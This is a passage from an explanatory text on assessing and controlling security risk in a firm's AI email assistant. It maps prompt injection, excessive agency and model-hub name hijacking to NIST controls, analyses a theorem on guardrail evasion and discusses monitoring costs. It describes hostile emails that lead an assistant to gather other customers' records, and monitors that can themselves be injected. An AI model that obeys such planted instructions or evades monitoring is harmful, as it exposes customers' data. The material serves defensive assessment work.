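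The threshold depends on invented probabilities. If the provider cut each firm's own risk only to 1% and added a shared risk of 1%, any extra cost from failing together would make the group worse off. The email firm has little reason to consider that extra cost if others bear most of it. It and the other 99 firms would each choose the provider that lowered their own risk. An insurer covering all of them, or a government that depended on their services, might prefer them to use several providers.

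## Choosing controls and dividing responsibility for them

An estimate of annual losses gives the email firm an upper limit on what it should spend to prevent them. The firm still has to choose controls and decide who will operate each one, because much of its service runs on other companies' machines. US federal agencies choose controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many other organisations also use.

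### From a baseline to a list of controls

SP 800-53 groups its controls into families, such as access control (AC), system and information integrity (SI) and supply chain risk management (SR). Each control has a requirement and a discussion of how to meet it. AC-06 (least privilege), for example, limits people and programs to the access their work requires. Some controls have enhancements that make them stricter, and some contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it will scan for software flaws.

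An organisation starts from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls, so it doesn't have to consider every control in the catalogue. To choose the baseline, it separately rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do as low, moderate or high, and uses the highest of the three ratings. It then tailors the baseline by dropping controls that don't apply, adding others for risks the baseline doesn't cover, and specifying details that the controls leave open. It records the result in a system security plan.

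The firm might choose low for that first rating, reasoning that the email assistant only answers routine questions. But the low baseline includes neither AC-06 nor SI-10 (input validation), and both are important against prompt injection. If the firm considers what the assistant can read as well as what it usually writes, it will probably rate confidentiality as moderate or higher and start with both controls.

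### How SAFE-AI maps threats to controls

An assessor can't tell from the baselines which controls matter most for a language model. Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI in April 2025 partly because NIST had not yet published guidance on securing AI systems. They matched each threat they took from ATLAS to existing SP 800-53 controls. Their main table has a row for each threat and a column for each of the framework's four system elements: environment, platform, model and data. Each row also describes the concern and the risk that would remain.

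A control can appear under several elements because it means something different in each. Kressel and colleagues list AC-06 under all four elements as a control for preventing the loss of a model. At the email firm, that could mean limiting who can delete files from the rented storage, who can administer the assistant's software, who can replace the model and who can alter the training emails.

SAFE-AI changes only three of the seven steps in NIST's Risk Management Framework. In the Prepare step, it adds to four of the 18 tasks. The organisation brings in AI specialists, reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate, includes AI threats in its organisation-wide risk assessment, and checks that the controls shared by its systems also suit AI. In the Select step, the organisation uses the mapping to choose and tailor controls, assign them to the four elements and document them. In the Assess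 step, SAFE-AI gives assessors extra interview questions.

Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect. Going by the baselines they list, an organisation with the full moderate baseline would already have 78 of them but lack 22, including penetration testing (CA-08), signed components (CM-14) and provenance (SR-04). This overlap supports the view that conventional methods mostly need tailoring, although an organisation may have a control without applying it to the model. For example, the email firm may carefully limit its accountants' access but still let the assistant read everything.

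The mapping is uneven. For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues recommend access controls, continual testing and records of normal performance, but the columns list only SR-03, a supply chain control. An assessor who copied the control numbers without reading the text would miss most of the advice.

### Prompt injection, from threat to residual risk

Suppose the assessor looks up the threat of a hostile email that tells the assistant to collect other customers' records. SAFE-AI classifies this as indirect prompt injection because the model reads the instructions in outside material during its normal work. SAFE-AI lists six controls for this threat, all under the platform element. The last column shows how they apply to the email firm.

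| Control | Name | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06 | Least privilege | Let the account open only the sender's record |
| AU-06 | Audit record review | Check the logs for emails that led to unusual queries |
| CM-05 | Access restrictions for change | Let only named engineers alter the standing instructions |
| SI-03 | Malicious code protection | Scan emails and attachments |
| SI-04 | System monitoring | Raise an alert when one email triggers many queries |
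| SI-10 | Input validation | Filter hostile text and mark the rest as untrusted |

These controls differ in value, but the table does not rank them. Suppose the firm has 10,000 customers and receives 40 hostile emails a year, each with a 5% chance of exposing the whole database. It can expect two successful attacks a year. A filter that stopped 90% of the emails would reduce that to 0.2, which would still expose an average of 2,000 records a year. Restricting the account (AC-06) would leave two successful attacks a year but expose only one record each time. If the firm could afford only one of the six controls, it should therefore choose AC-06.

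Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains despite the controls, because hostile instructions can come from any source the organisation doesn't control. Nobody can inspect a model's reasoning as they would ordinary program code, and a prompt that looks harmless may exploit an unknown flaw. At the email firm, a hostile email could still cause the assistant to promise its sender a refund, since that requires no access to anyone else's record.

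SAFE-AI gives this residual risk no score, so the assessor has to estimate it before a senior official can decide whether to accept it. The official also needs to see related threats. Kressel and colleagues list excessive agency in a separate row, with separation of duties (AC-05), least functionality (CM-07) and advice to require human approval for all actions. An assessor who looked up only prompt injection would not find that advice. Having a person approve every reply would defeat the purpose of the assistant, but the firm could reasonably require approval for refunds.

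### Checking that the controls work

Once the controls are in place, an assessment team writes a plan, examines each control and reports what it found. The firm repairs what it can, the team checks the repairs, and the firm then writes a plan of action and milestones with deadlines for the remaining problems. SAFE-AI keeps these reporting requirements unchanged and adds interview questions with expected answers, organised by control and system element.

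The questions should help an assessor who is new to AI. Interviews are a poor way to check a control against prompt injection, though, because an engineer can sincerely believe that a filter works when it doesn't. The team would learn more by sending the assistant emails that contain injection attempts.

Even then, the result may not fit the usual verdict of satisfied or not satisfied. One trial is usually enough to show whether an account locks after five failed logins as required. But if an email filter stops 188 of 200 hostile messages, the team needs to have decided beforehand whether a 94% success rate is good enough. The existing process lets the team write a minimum rate into the assessment plan, but a team used to ordinary software may not think to do so.

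### The NIST overlays so far

NIST is preparing its own guidance in the form of overlays, which are sets of controls tailored to particular kinds of system. On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* to comply with an executive order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays cover the same systems as before, and the new name does not refer to AI more capable than people.

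No overlay had reached even a full public draft by then. The project page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and one annotated outline from January 2026.

| Planned report | Subject | Published by October 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Part of the annotated outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Annotated outline with sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Use case proposed in the concept paper |
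| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Use case proposed in the concept paper |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | Use cases proposed in the concept paper |

In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue drafts of the first two reports by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The email firm would need the overlays for generative AI and single agents, and the one for single agents comes last.

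Predictive AI forecasts or classifies things. The outline's two examples are a system that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants. To build the overlay, NIST matches attacks from its 2025 catalogue of adversarial machine learning to SP 800-53 controls, sets aside the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailors the rest. NIST assumes that the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline, and asks reviewers whether this is reasonable.

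The sample entries show that the tailoring can be light. All 11 controls in the summary table have additions to the discussion, but none has a changed requirement, and only one, vulnerability scanning, has a recommended value for a blank. Under the new text for AC-06, organisations should define minimum access rights for models and data pipelines as well as for people. An assessor who followed it would have good reason to question the email assistant's access to the whole database.

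The outline names 48 other candidates, including SI-15, which covers filtering a system's output. SI-15 is not among SAFE-AI's 100 controls, although it would let the email firm block a reply containing another customer's record. The two groups of specialists chose different controls from the same catalogue, so an assessor would benefit from comparing their lists. NIST also asks reviewers whether the overlay needs controls that SP 800-53 doesn't contain, so it has not assumed that tailoring will be enough.

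The list of attacks that the overlays draw on is changing too. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately. The agent overlay will presumably have to follow the new edition, or it would leave out some of the attacks that matter most to its users.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also developing a broader document, a profile based on its Cybersecurity Framework. The framework describes the results a security programme should achieve, and a profile applies those results to one group or technology. An overlay is more specific than a profile. For example, the profile might call for an organisation to manage access to its AI systems, while an overlay would identify AC-06 and explain how to apply it to a model.

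The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out on December 16, 2025, with comments due by January 30. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, it has three focus areas. The first, Secure, covers problems that arise when organisations bring AI into their systems, with AI in customer service as one example. The other two cover using AI for defence and resisting attacks carried out with AI.

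The profile therefore covers attackers' use of AI, which is outside the scope of an overlay that protects a particular AI system. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026. Until it does, the email firm can use the preliminary version as a checklist of topics, but should expect the details to change.

### What the firm inherits from its cloud provider

After choosing a control, an organisation still has to establish who will operate it. The email firm inherits some controls entirely, such as the generators at the cloud provider's data centre. Others are hybrid, meaning the provider does part of the work and the customer does the rest. Kressel and colleagues expect most controls on AI services to be hybrid, and advise organisations to document exactly which parts they inherit. The email firm might divide responsibility as follows.

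| Control | Cloud provider's part | Email firm's part |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power (PE-11) | Run the generators | None |
| Flaw repair (SI-02) | Update the database service | Update the gateway package |
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Offer detailed permission settings | Restrict the assistant's account |
| Log review (AU-06) | Record each database query | Read the records and follow up |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Perhaps offer a filter for hostile prompts | Switch the filter on and test it |

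Specialists call this division shared responsibility. Its main weakness is that both sides can do what they promised and still leave a gap. An auditor may confirm that the provider applies least privilege, but that finding covers only the provider's own staff and systems. If the email firm's assessor marks the least privilege control (AC-06) as inherited based on that report, nobody will examine the assistant's account.

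The firm also has to take the inherited part largely on trust, because it can't inspect the provider's machines. It can ask for an audit report and look for a list of duties the auditor assumed customers would carry out. The firm should include those duties in its own plan.

### A deleted model name

Responsibility is harder to divide when a third party is involved. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers could take over the names of deleted model publishers. A model hub usually identifies a model by the publisher's name and the model's name. If a publisher deletes its account and the hub lets others register the name, an attacker can register it and upload a different model at the old address. Software that fetches the model by name will then download the attacker's file.

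A cloud provider can pass the problem on by offering the hub's models in its own catalogue. Customers who see a familiar name on a trusted company's page may assume the company has checked the model. The cloud provider may consider the hub responsible for names, and the hub may expect users to check what they download. Each party could prevent the attack in a different way.

| Party | What it controls | What it could do |
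|---|---|---|
| Hub | Who can register a name | Permanently retire the names of deleted publishers |
| Cloud provider | Which models appear in its catalogue | Keep verified copies and remove entries whose publisher has changed |
| Email firm | Which file its software loads | Specify an exact version, check its fingerprint and keep a copy |

The firm's own measure is the most dependable because it works even if the other two fail. If the firm's software requests an exact version that no longer exists, the download fails, which causes an outage but keeps the firm from running the attacker's model.

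SP 800-53 already includes controls for provenance (SR-04) and component authenticity (SR-11), and SAFE-AI lists both against tampering with a supplier's model. But a reader can't tell from the catalogue which of three companies should carry them out. Kressel and colleagues note that the way a model is hosted may limit a customer's control over changes to it. A customer that only uses a hosted service also has no model file to check.

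### NIST's 23 multi-cloud challenges

Using several cloud providers can protect a firm from a failure at any one of them. The email firm might keep its database with one provider and a standby copy of the assistant with another. It would then have to divide responsibility for each hybrid control with each provider separately, probably in different ways.

In August 2026 NIST published a draft report on multi-cloud environments. *NIST Warns of Unique Security Risks in Multi-Cloud Environments* (Coker, 2026) reports that the draft identifies 23 challenges, which arise largely because providers have their own security models, tools, settings and rules on shared responsibility. Some concern access. For example, a customer may be unable to verify whether every provider uses multi-factor authentication on the systems behind its service. The customer may also need to check the outside companies those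 providers depend on.

Others concern information the customer needs. Providers report vulnerabilities at different times and in different formats, and customers may have no way to scan the systems themselves. Incident reports can arrive late or incomplete. Providers often decline to share their disaster recovery plans, citing security, and seldom share test results. If the email firm moved its assistant to the standby provider during an outage, it might only then learn how well that provider had prepared.

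Many of these problems exist with a single provider, but a second makes them worse because the firm has to reconcile two sets of settings, logs and reports. The use of a stolen key might appear as a suspicious login in one provider's records and an ordinary request in the other's, with nobody comparing the two.

NIST presents the 23 challenges as a description of the problem to guide later work, and their number doesn't show how often they lead to breaches. They are not specific to AI, but they apply readily to AI services because a company that hosts a model is one more provider with its own logs, settings and incident-reporting policy. A firm could therefore have a multi-provider service without having decided to use more than one cloud.

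NIST has acknowledged that duties are unclear in AI services too. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. One area for future work is clarifying how model developers, the organisations that deploy their models and users should coordinate and divide responsibility when something goes wrong.

### An audit of three AI governance frameworks

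Some critics think the frameworks themselves leave organisations exposed. Madhavan and colleagues tried to measure the problem in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) by auditing three documents. One was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance on trustworthy AI and is separate from the seven-step Risk Management Framework. The others were a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which deals with ethics.

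Five researchers read each document line by line, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it exactly as written. In NIST's framework, for example, they objected to the undefined phrase "acceptable limits", which two developers could interpret very differently. The researchers' judgements were consistent, with agreement scores between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

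They recorded 136 concerns: 78 in NIST's framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. They sorted these by root cause, such as an under-defined process or an ambiguous specification, and rated each for probability and severity. Four experts from industry reviewed a selection that favoured the most serious concerns, and a concern was kept only if at least three of them supported it. The researchers then calculated four metrics.

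| Metric | Calculation | NIST | ALTAI | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index | Average of probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4) | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Each root cause's share of the total risk score, averaged | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | Each root cause's share of the concerns × its share of the total risk score, added up | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
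| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |

The best-known result is a figure of 69.23% for NIST's framework, which is the share of the auditors' own concerns that they rated as serious. It is described as the share of identified risks that the framework leaves unaddressed, but the calculation doesn't count the AI threats that the framework covers or misses. An excellent framework with only two faults, both rated high, would have a gap of 100%, and adding a few trivial faults would reduce that gap.

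The figures are also inconsistent. Madhavan and colleagues report that 49 of the 78 NIST concerns (62.8%) were high or extremely high, but elsewhere they give the gap as 56.41%. Their counts for the ICO toolkit and ALTAI work out to 63.3% and 60.7%, while the published figures are 80% and 75%. They may have used different cut-offs for the counts and the metric. On the counts, however, the three documents are almost level, and the ICO toolkit no longer looks much weaker than the other two.

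Two of the other metrics have misleading names. The Root Cause Vulnerability Score depends only on the number of root causes, because it averages shares that must add up to 1. ALTAI had three root causes, which gives 0.33, and the others had four, which gives 0.25. The Attack Vector Potential Index mainly shows how far the concerns cluster under one cause. Using the number of concerns for both shares reproduces all three published values to two decimal places. A document with a single harmless fault would score the maximum of 1 on this index.

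The 136 concerns may still be valid. Vague instructions can cause trouble, and a firm that had to track its assistant's behaviour "regularly" might do so only once a year. The researchers' examples are less persuasive. They link gaps in NIST's framework to a 2017 leak at Cloudflare and a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving car, but both happened before NIST published the framework in January 2023, so following it can't have caused them.

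The researchers concede that they "do not suggest these frameworks fail at their original missions". They argue that organisations rely on the documents for security although they were written for other purposes. That is a fair warning to a firm that plans to follow only the AI framework, but it is not evidence against SP 800-53 or SP 800-30, which the researchers did not audit. One of their four experts recommended SP 800-30 for thorough risk assessments, and their own scoring method draws on it.

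The audit also assessed each document separately, but organisations can combine them. SAFE-AI, for example, uses NIST's AI framework to help an organisation set its risk tolerance, then takes controls from SP 800-53. The audited version of NIST's AI framework may also soon be out of date. On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

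### Tailoring existing frameworks or writing new ones

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page that predates the overlay project's renaming, argues for tailoring. An AI system relies on ordinary computing infrastructure, so its security does too. Many organisations already know how to plan, implement and assess SP 800-53 controls, and can manage AI risks with methods like those they use for other software.

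The attacks on LiteLLM fit this argument because they exploited lapses in ordinary controls. A separate AI framework might even have made matters worse if one team had followed it, another had managed the release process, and neither had checked their shared credentials.

Supporters of new frameworks can reply that a model is not just another program, and even SAFE-AI's account of residual risk largely supports this point. But a new framework would not eliminate prompt injection either. The firm would still have to restrict the assistant's access, test its behaviour and accept the remaining risk, and SP 800-53 already directly supports restricting access.

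The objection is stronger where a control has no obvious equivalent for AI. A firm could interpret the configuration controls broadly enough to cover how its model, instructions and filters affect one another, but an assessor who read those controls in the ordinary way would check only version numbers. NIST could solve that by adding a control to the catalogue, which would be much less disruptive than replacing the catalogue.

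Tailoring also has drawbacks. The email firm could end up having to reconcile a baseline, SAFE-AI's 100 controls, two overlays, a profile and separate advice on using several clouds. A large agency can employ people to do this, but a small company might do better with a short list that starts with the assistant's permissions, even if specialists considered it incomplete. Delay is another problem, because the firm already runs an agent and NIST doesn't expect to finish its overlay for agents until 2027.

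Neither approach settles how companies divide duties between them. The firm can write "the hub will retire deleted names" in its security plan, but the hub has not agreed to it. A new framework would have the same limitation if only customers followed it. To bind a supplier, the firm would need a contract, a law or enough buying power to insist, and small customers of a free model hub usually have none of these. Their practical choice is to perform the duties they can, such as checking a model's fingerprint, and to record the rest as residual risk.

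## Keeping an assessment up to date

The email firm's assessment describes the assistant as it was when the assessor finished. If an engineer later lets the assistant read a second database, the old scores and loss estimates may no longer apply, and somebody has to notice the change. Monitoring for such changes has been part of conventional frameworks for years. AI services make it harder because more of the system can change without the customer doing anything.

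### From three-year reviews to ongoing authorisation

US federal agencies once had to reauthorise every computer system every three years, so a risky change made just after a review could go unexamined until the next one. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reports that the rule was 14 years old when NIST published a guide to help agencies move away from it. That guide, *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014), became part of the Risk Management Framework's second revision in 2018. The revision also added a task for ongoing authorisation to the Monitor step (NIST, 2021).

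Under ongoing authorisation, a senior official receives current information about a system and reconsiders its risk at agreed intervals or after certain events. Federal News Network's *NIST tells agencies how to get ready for continuous monitoring* lists the events NIST suggested, including new threat information, a rise in weaknesses found, new business requirements, and significant changes to the system, its shared controls or its surroundings. A serious event may call for a full reauthorisation.

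Conventional methods therefore allow for systems to change. A supplier's new model would count as a change in the system or its surroundings. But the email firm still has to find out that the model has changed and decide whether the change is significant.

### Which changes a cloud provider must announce

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has rules on when providers must tell customers about changes. Its *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into three main types.

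| Type of change | Example | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary updates to software or libraries | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customers' data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects customers' data in a new way, such as training on it | At least 30 business days before work starts, with further notices later |

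Providers that already have a certification must follow these rules from January 1, 2027, although some have a grace period. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) adds that providers must submit quarterly reports.

Even under these rules, a customer might not hear about an added model until two weeks after it appeared. FedRAMP's examples don't mention replacing one version of a model with another, so providers could disagree about whether that is routine. Providers normally don't have to give notice of library updates, and the malicious gateway of March 2026 looked like an ordinary library update. The email firm isn't a federal agency, so it would probably have to negotiate similar notices in its own contract.

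### Four changes the customer may not notice

Suppose the email firm now sends emails in some languages to a hosted model and lets the assistant look up delivery rules on a courier's website. Four parts of the service could then change without the firm releasing a new version. The triggers below are suggestions for this firm.

| What changes | How it could happen | What should trigger reassessment | What to check again |
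|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider puts a new version behind the same name | A notice, a new version number or worse results on a fixed set of test emails | How often prompt injection works, and whether the filters still suit the model |
| Retrieved document | The courier, or someone who has broken into its website, edits a page | A new source, a change in who can edit a source, or a page containing instructions to an AI | What the assistant can do after reading the page |
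| Agent's permissions | An engineer widens the account's access to fix a fault | Any new data, tool or action within the account's reach | The impact score and every attack path through the account |
| Dependency | A rebuild fetches a newer gateway or one of the packages it needs | A changed fingerprint, a security warning or a breach at the project that maintains it | Which keys the package could read |

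Most of these events call for reassessing one part of the system. A new gateway version, for example, wouldn't change the cost of losing the customer database.

For the hosted model, the firm needs to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the assistant resisted 188 of 200 hostile test emails with the old version, and the firm decides to investigate if it resists 180 or fewer in a later test. If each email still has a 6% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, a test will fall that low about 1.8% of the time. Daily testing would therefore produce six or seven false alarms a year, and weekly testing about one. But if the emails' success rate had risen to 10%, a single test would detect the change only slightly more than half the time.

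A new model can also increase risk while passing all the old tests. The UK AI Security Institute made the mistake of keeping old permissions for more capable models. To avoid this, the email firm should reconsider the assistant's access when it moves to a much more capable model, even if that model is better at resisting hostile emails.

Web pages change too often for the firm to reassess after every edit, so it is more practical to reassess when there is a change in who can edit a page. Permissions are easier to watch because the firm controls them. A script could compare the account's access with an approved list every day.

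A dependency can become dangerous without changing, because someone may discover a flaw in a version the firm has used for months. The firm therefore has to follow security warnings as well as compare fingerprints. Quarterly reports would be too slow for an attack like the one in March, when the malicious gateway was available for about 40 minutes.

### NIST's mathematical argument for constant updating

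On June 9, 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists. NIST said the proof supported moving from a "one and done" security model to continuous monitoring and updating. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev asks whether any set of guardrails, including filters, policies and monitoring, can reliably block unacceptable prompts.

His main theorem concerns an idealised system and has four main ingredients.

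- The system accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.
- A policy determines which prompts are unacceptable, and the system blocks them.
- The set of blocked prompts is infinite. Vassilev argues that anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text, such as a question about the weather that the model is told to ignore.
- A checker, C, examines a statement, T, and a proposed proof, p. C(T, p) equals 1 only if T is true and p is a proof that the checker can verify.

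According to the theorem, for any checker there is a true statement T about the blocked prompts that the checker can never confirm, meaning that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p. Vassilev adapts the proof from Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

He uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number of bits. The proof has four steps.

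1. There are only finitely many algorithms of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one blocked prompt. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Imagine a program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
3. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store the number n. Storing one million takes only about 20 bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
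4. If the program ever output an x, an algorithm shorter than n bits would have produced it, and the statement would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program can never find a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

This shows that the checker can't prove some facts about the length of programs. The theorem doesn't establish Vassilev's further conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. The policy already blocks the prompts in the proof, and the unprovable statement is about how short a program could produce them. The theorem would hold even for a guardrail that blocked every prompt, which no prompt could evade.

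Such a guardrail would be useless, and attackers can very plausibly evade any useful one. Vassilev's better evidence for this is the ambiguity of language and the record of past attacks. He notes that a request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a criminal. He also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

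Another theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev assumes that the system has far fewer guardrails than possible prompts, and has every algorithm that outputs strings up to the limit. The number of prompts is now finite, so n can't grow forever. Any prompt can be output by a program that contains a copy of it, so if n is large enough, the statement is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, although it no longer involves a truth that the checker can't prove. For smaller values of n, the argument works only if the search program, including the checker, is shorter than n bits.

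Testing every prompt in a finite set is possible in principle, but Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to do so.

NIST draws three recommendations from this work: keep searching for new hostile prompts, keep updating the guardrails against them, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. These are sensible whether or not the theorem supports them. However, an impossibility result does not show how often attacks succeed. A filter that misses one hostile email in ten and one that misses one in a billion are both imperfect, but the email firm would treat them very differently.

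The theorem also doesn't show that updates help, because an updated set of guardrails is still finite. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford, but he doesn't estimate those costs. Attackers' costs may be falling too, since the NCSC found that AI attack tools search exhaustively and cost little to run. Limiting the damage is the most dependable of the three recommendations, because a restriction on the assistant's account applies whatever an email contains.

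### Ratings calculated from a project's files

An assessor repeating an assessment often needs to know whether a score changed because the system changed or because the assessor's judgment changed. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) addresses this by calculating ratings with fixed rules. The framework uses evidence such as configuration files, dependency lists and security scan reports to rate how feasible each attack technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue would be.

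The assessor first fixes the versions of the project and of ATLAS, then scores each control from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). For version pinning (specifying exact versions of dependencies), 0 means versions can change freely and 3 means they are fixed and verified. In the researchers' tests, a control with no visible evidence scored 0.

The rules then combine control scores into a score for each ATLAS mitigation, or defence. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, and the weakest of these counts. Others are alternatives, and the strongest of these counts. The mitigation's score is the lower of the two results:

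Mitigation score = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

Each technique has core mitigations, which block the attack directly, and optional ones, which give extra protection. The mitigations' scores determine the feasibility rating. The software tests the conditions below in order and stops at the first match.

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (most feasible) | Any core mitigation scores 0 |
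| 2 | Any core mitigation scores 1, or any optional one scores 0 |
| 1 | Any core mitigation scores 2, or any optional one scores 1 |
| 0 (least feasible) | Every core mitigation scores 3, and every optional one scores at least 2 |

Suppose the email firm wants to rate a supply chain attack through its gateway. It pins the gateway's version without verifying the download, which scores 2. It also has an automatically generated bill of materials (2) but no release fingerprints (0), and the rules treat these two as alternatives. The core mitigation therefore scores min(2, 2) = 2. If the only optional mitigation is a draft incident plan, which scores 1, the attack's feasibility is 1. If an engineer then lets the gateway's version change freely, the pinning score falls to 0, which lowers the core mitigation to 0 and raises feasibility to 3. The assessor can trace the new rating to one line in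 a file.

The system's owner supplies or approves a separate impact rating from 0 to 3. The framework can multiply feasibility by impact for each technique and add up the results, but Huang and colleagues describe the total as a rough summary, not a measure of real-world risk.

### What the formal checks and test cases show

Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check four properties of the rules for every possible combination of scores.

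| Property | Meaning | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Every mitigation score and feasibility rating stays between 0 and 3 | 86 |
| Totality | Every technique always gets a rating | 54 |
| Ordered consistency | The software always chooses the highest rating whose condition holds | 108 |
| Monotonicity | Strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible | 54 |

All 302 checks passed. This is strong evidence that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't show that the rules describe attacks correctly. Rules that gave every technique a rating of 3, regardless of the evidence, could pass all four kinds of check.

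The researchers tested the framework on five open-source AI projects, using the 15 of its 62 controls for which public files could provide evidence. Those 15 controls covered 54 ATLAS techniques. The researchers recalculated the ratings as if each project had the strongest possible version of up to eight controls, such as vulnerability scanning and a bill of materials. They gave every technique an impact of 2.

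| Project | Techniques rated 3, before and after | Techniques rated 0, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 | 198 → 184 |
| vLLM | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 232 → 210 |
| Ultralytics | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 | 298 → 256 |
| TorchServe | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 268 → 230 |
| Cassava example | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 | 324 → 266 |

Under the rules, stronger controls never raise a rating, so the totals could only stay the same or fall. Even so, every project still had at least 19 techniques at the highest rating. General improvements don't help much against a technique whose core mitigation is missing. In a more realistic test, the researchers added an automated bill of materials and code scanning to copies of KServe and vLLM. Only one technique's rating changed in each project, from 1 to 0.

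The choice of rules also matters. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all 54 techniques scored 3 in all five projects, both before and after the improvements. That version was as repeatable as the original but couldn't be used to tell a well-run project from a badly run one.

People still have to assign the control scores. A second assessor scored two of the projects, matching the first exactly on 18 of 30 scores and coming within one level on 29. Huang and colleagues consider such differences unlikely to dominate the ratings. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. A 0 for a mandatory control in a core mitigation automatically gives the technique the highest rating, so a one-level disagreement there can change the rating substantially.

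### Why a repeatable rating can still be wrong

In the tests, the evidence for access control came from documents such as a project's README file, which may describe permissions that nobody has enforced. Missing evidence can cause the opposite error, since a company may have a good incident plan that it doesn't publish. Genuine evidence can also mislead. In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the company's own pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0, so a score for signed releases could have stayed high.

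Huang and colleagues state that their ratings don't estimate how often attacks occur or model attackers who adapt. If attempts on the email assistant rose from four a year to 40, its feasibility ratings would stay the same, so the firm would need a separate estimate of frequency to calculate its expected losses. If criminals invented a technique missing from the chosen version of ATLAS, it would have no rating. The tests used a version from November 2025, and MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

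The framework is therefore better suited to detecting changes than to measuring risk. The email firm could recalculate the ratings whenever its files changed and investigate any increases, but it would need other evidence to decide whether it was safe when a rating stayed the same.

### The costs of continuous assessment

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems in use. Participants included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. The report is good evidence of the problems practitioners face, but it doesn't measure how common or expensive those problems are.

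One problem was getting information from suppliers. A participant said of outside applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Suppliers may have good reasons to withhold their logs, which can contain personal data or fall under privacy commitments to other customers. Even the logs a firm can get may be scattered across several systems. To explain one bad reply, the email firm might need records from the mail server, the gateway, the hosted model and the database.

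The firm could keep its own copy of everything it sends to the hosted model and receives back, without needing the supplier's permission. But the copies would contain customers' private details, so they would need protection, a deletion date and an entry in the inventory.

False alarms can take even more time than collecting the logs. Suppose the firm receives 300 emails a day, and 40 of the year's 109,500 are hostile. A monitor that catches 90% of the hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 36 genuine alerts and about 1,095 false ones, so about one alert in 31 would be genuine. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 188 hours a year, or nearly five working weeks. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 24 hours, but a stricter monitor would probably miss more attacks.

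Staff also need to know how to respond to an alert. Workshop participants said that plans for responding to anomalies were often unclear, and that organisations struggled to hire qualified people, train existing staff and keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Rao and colleagues report interest in using language models to do some of the reviewing. This could save the email firm time, but a model that checks hostile emails may itself be open to prompt injection.

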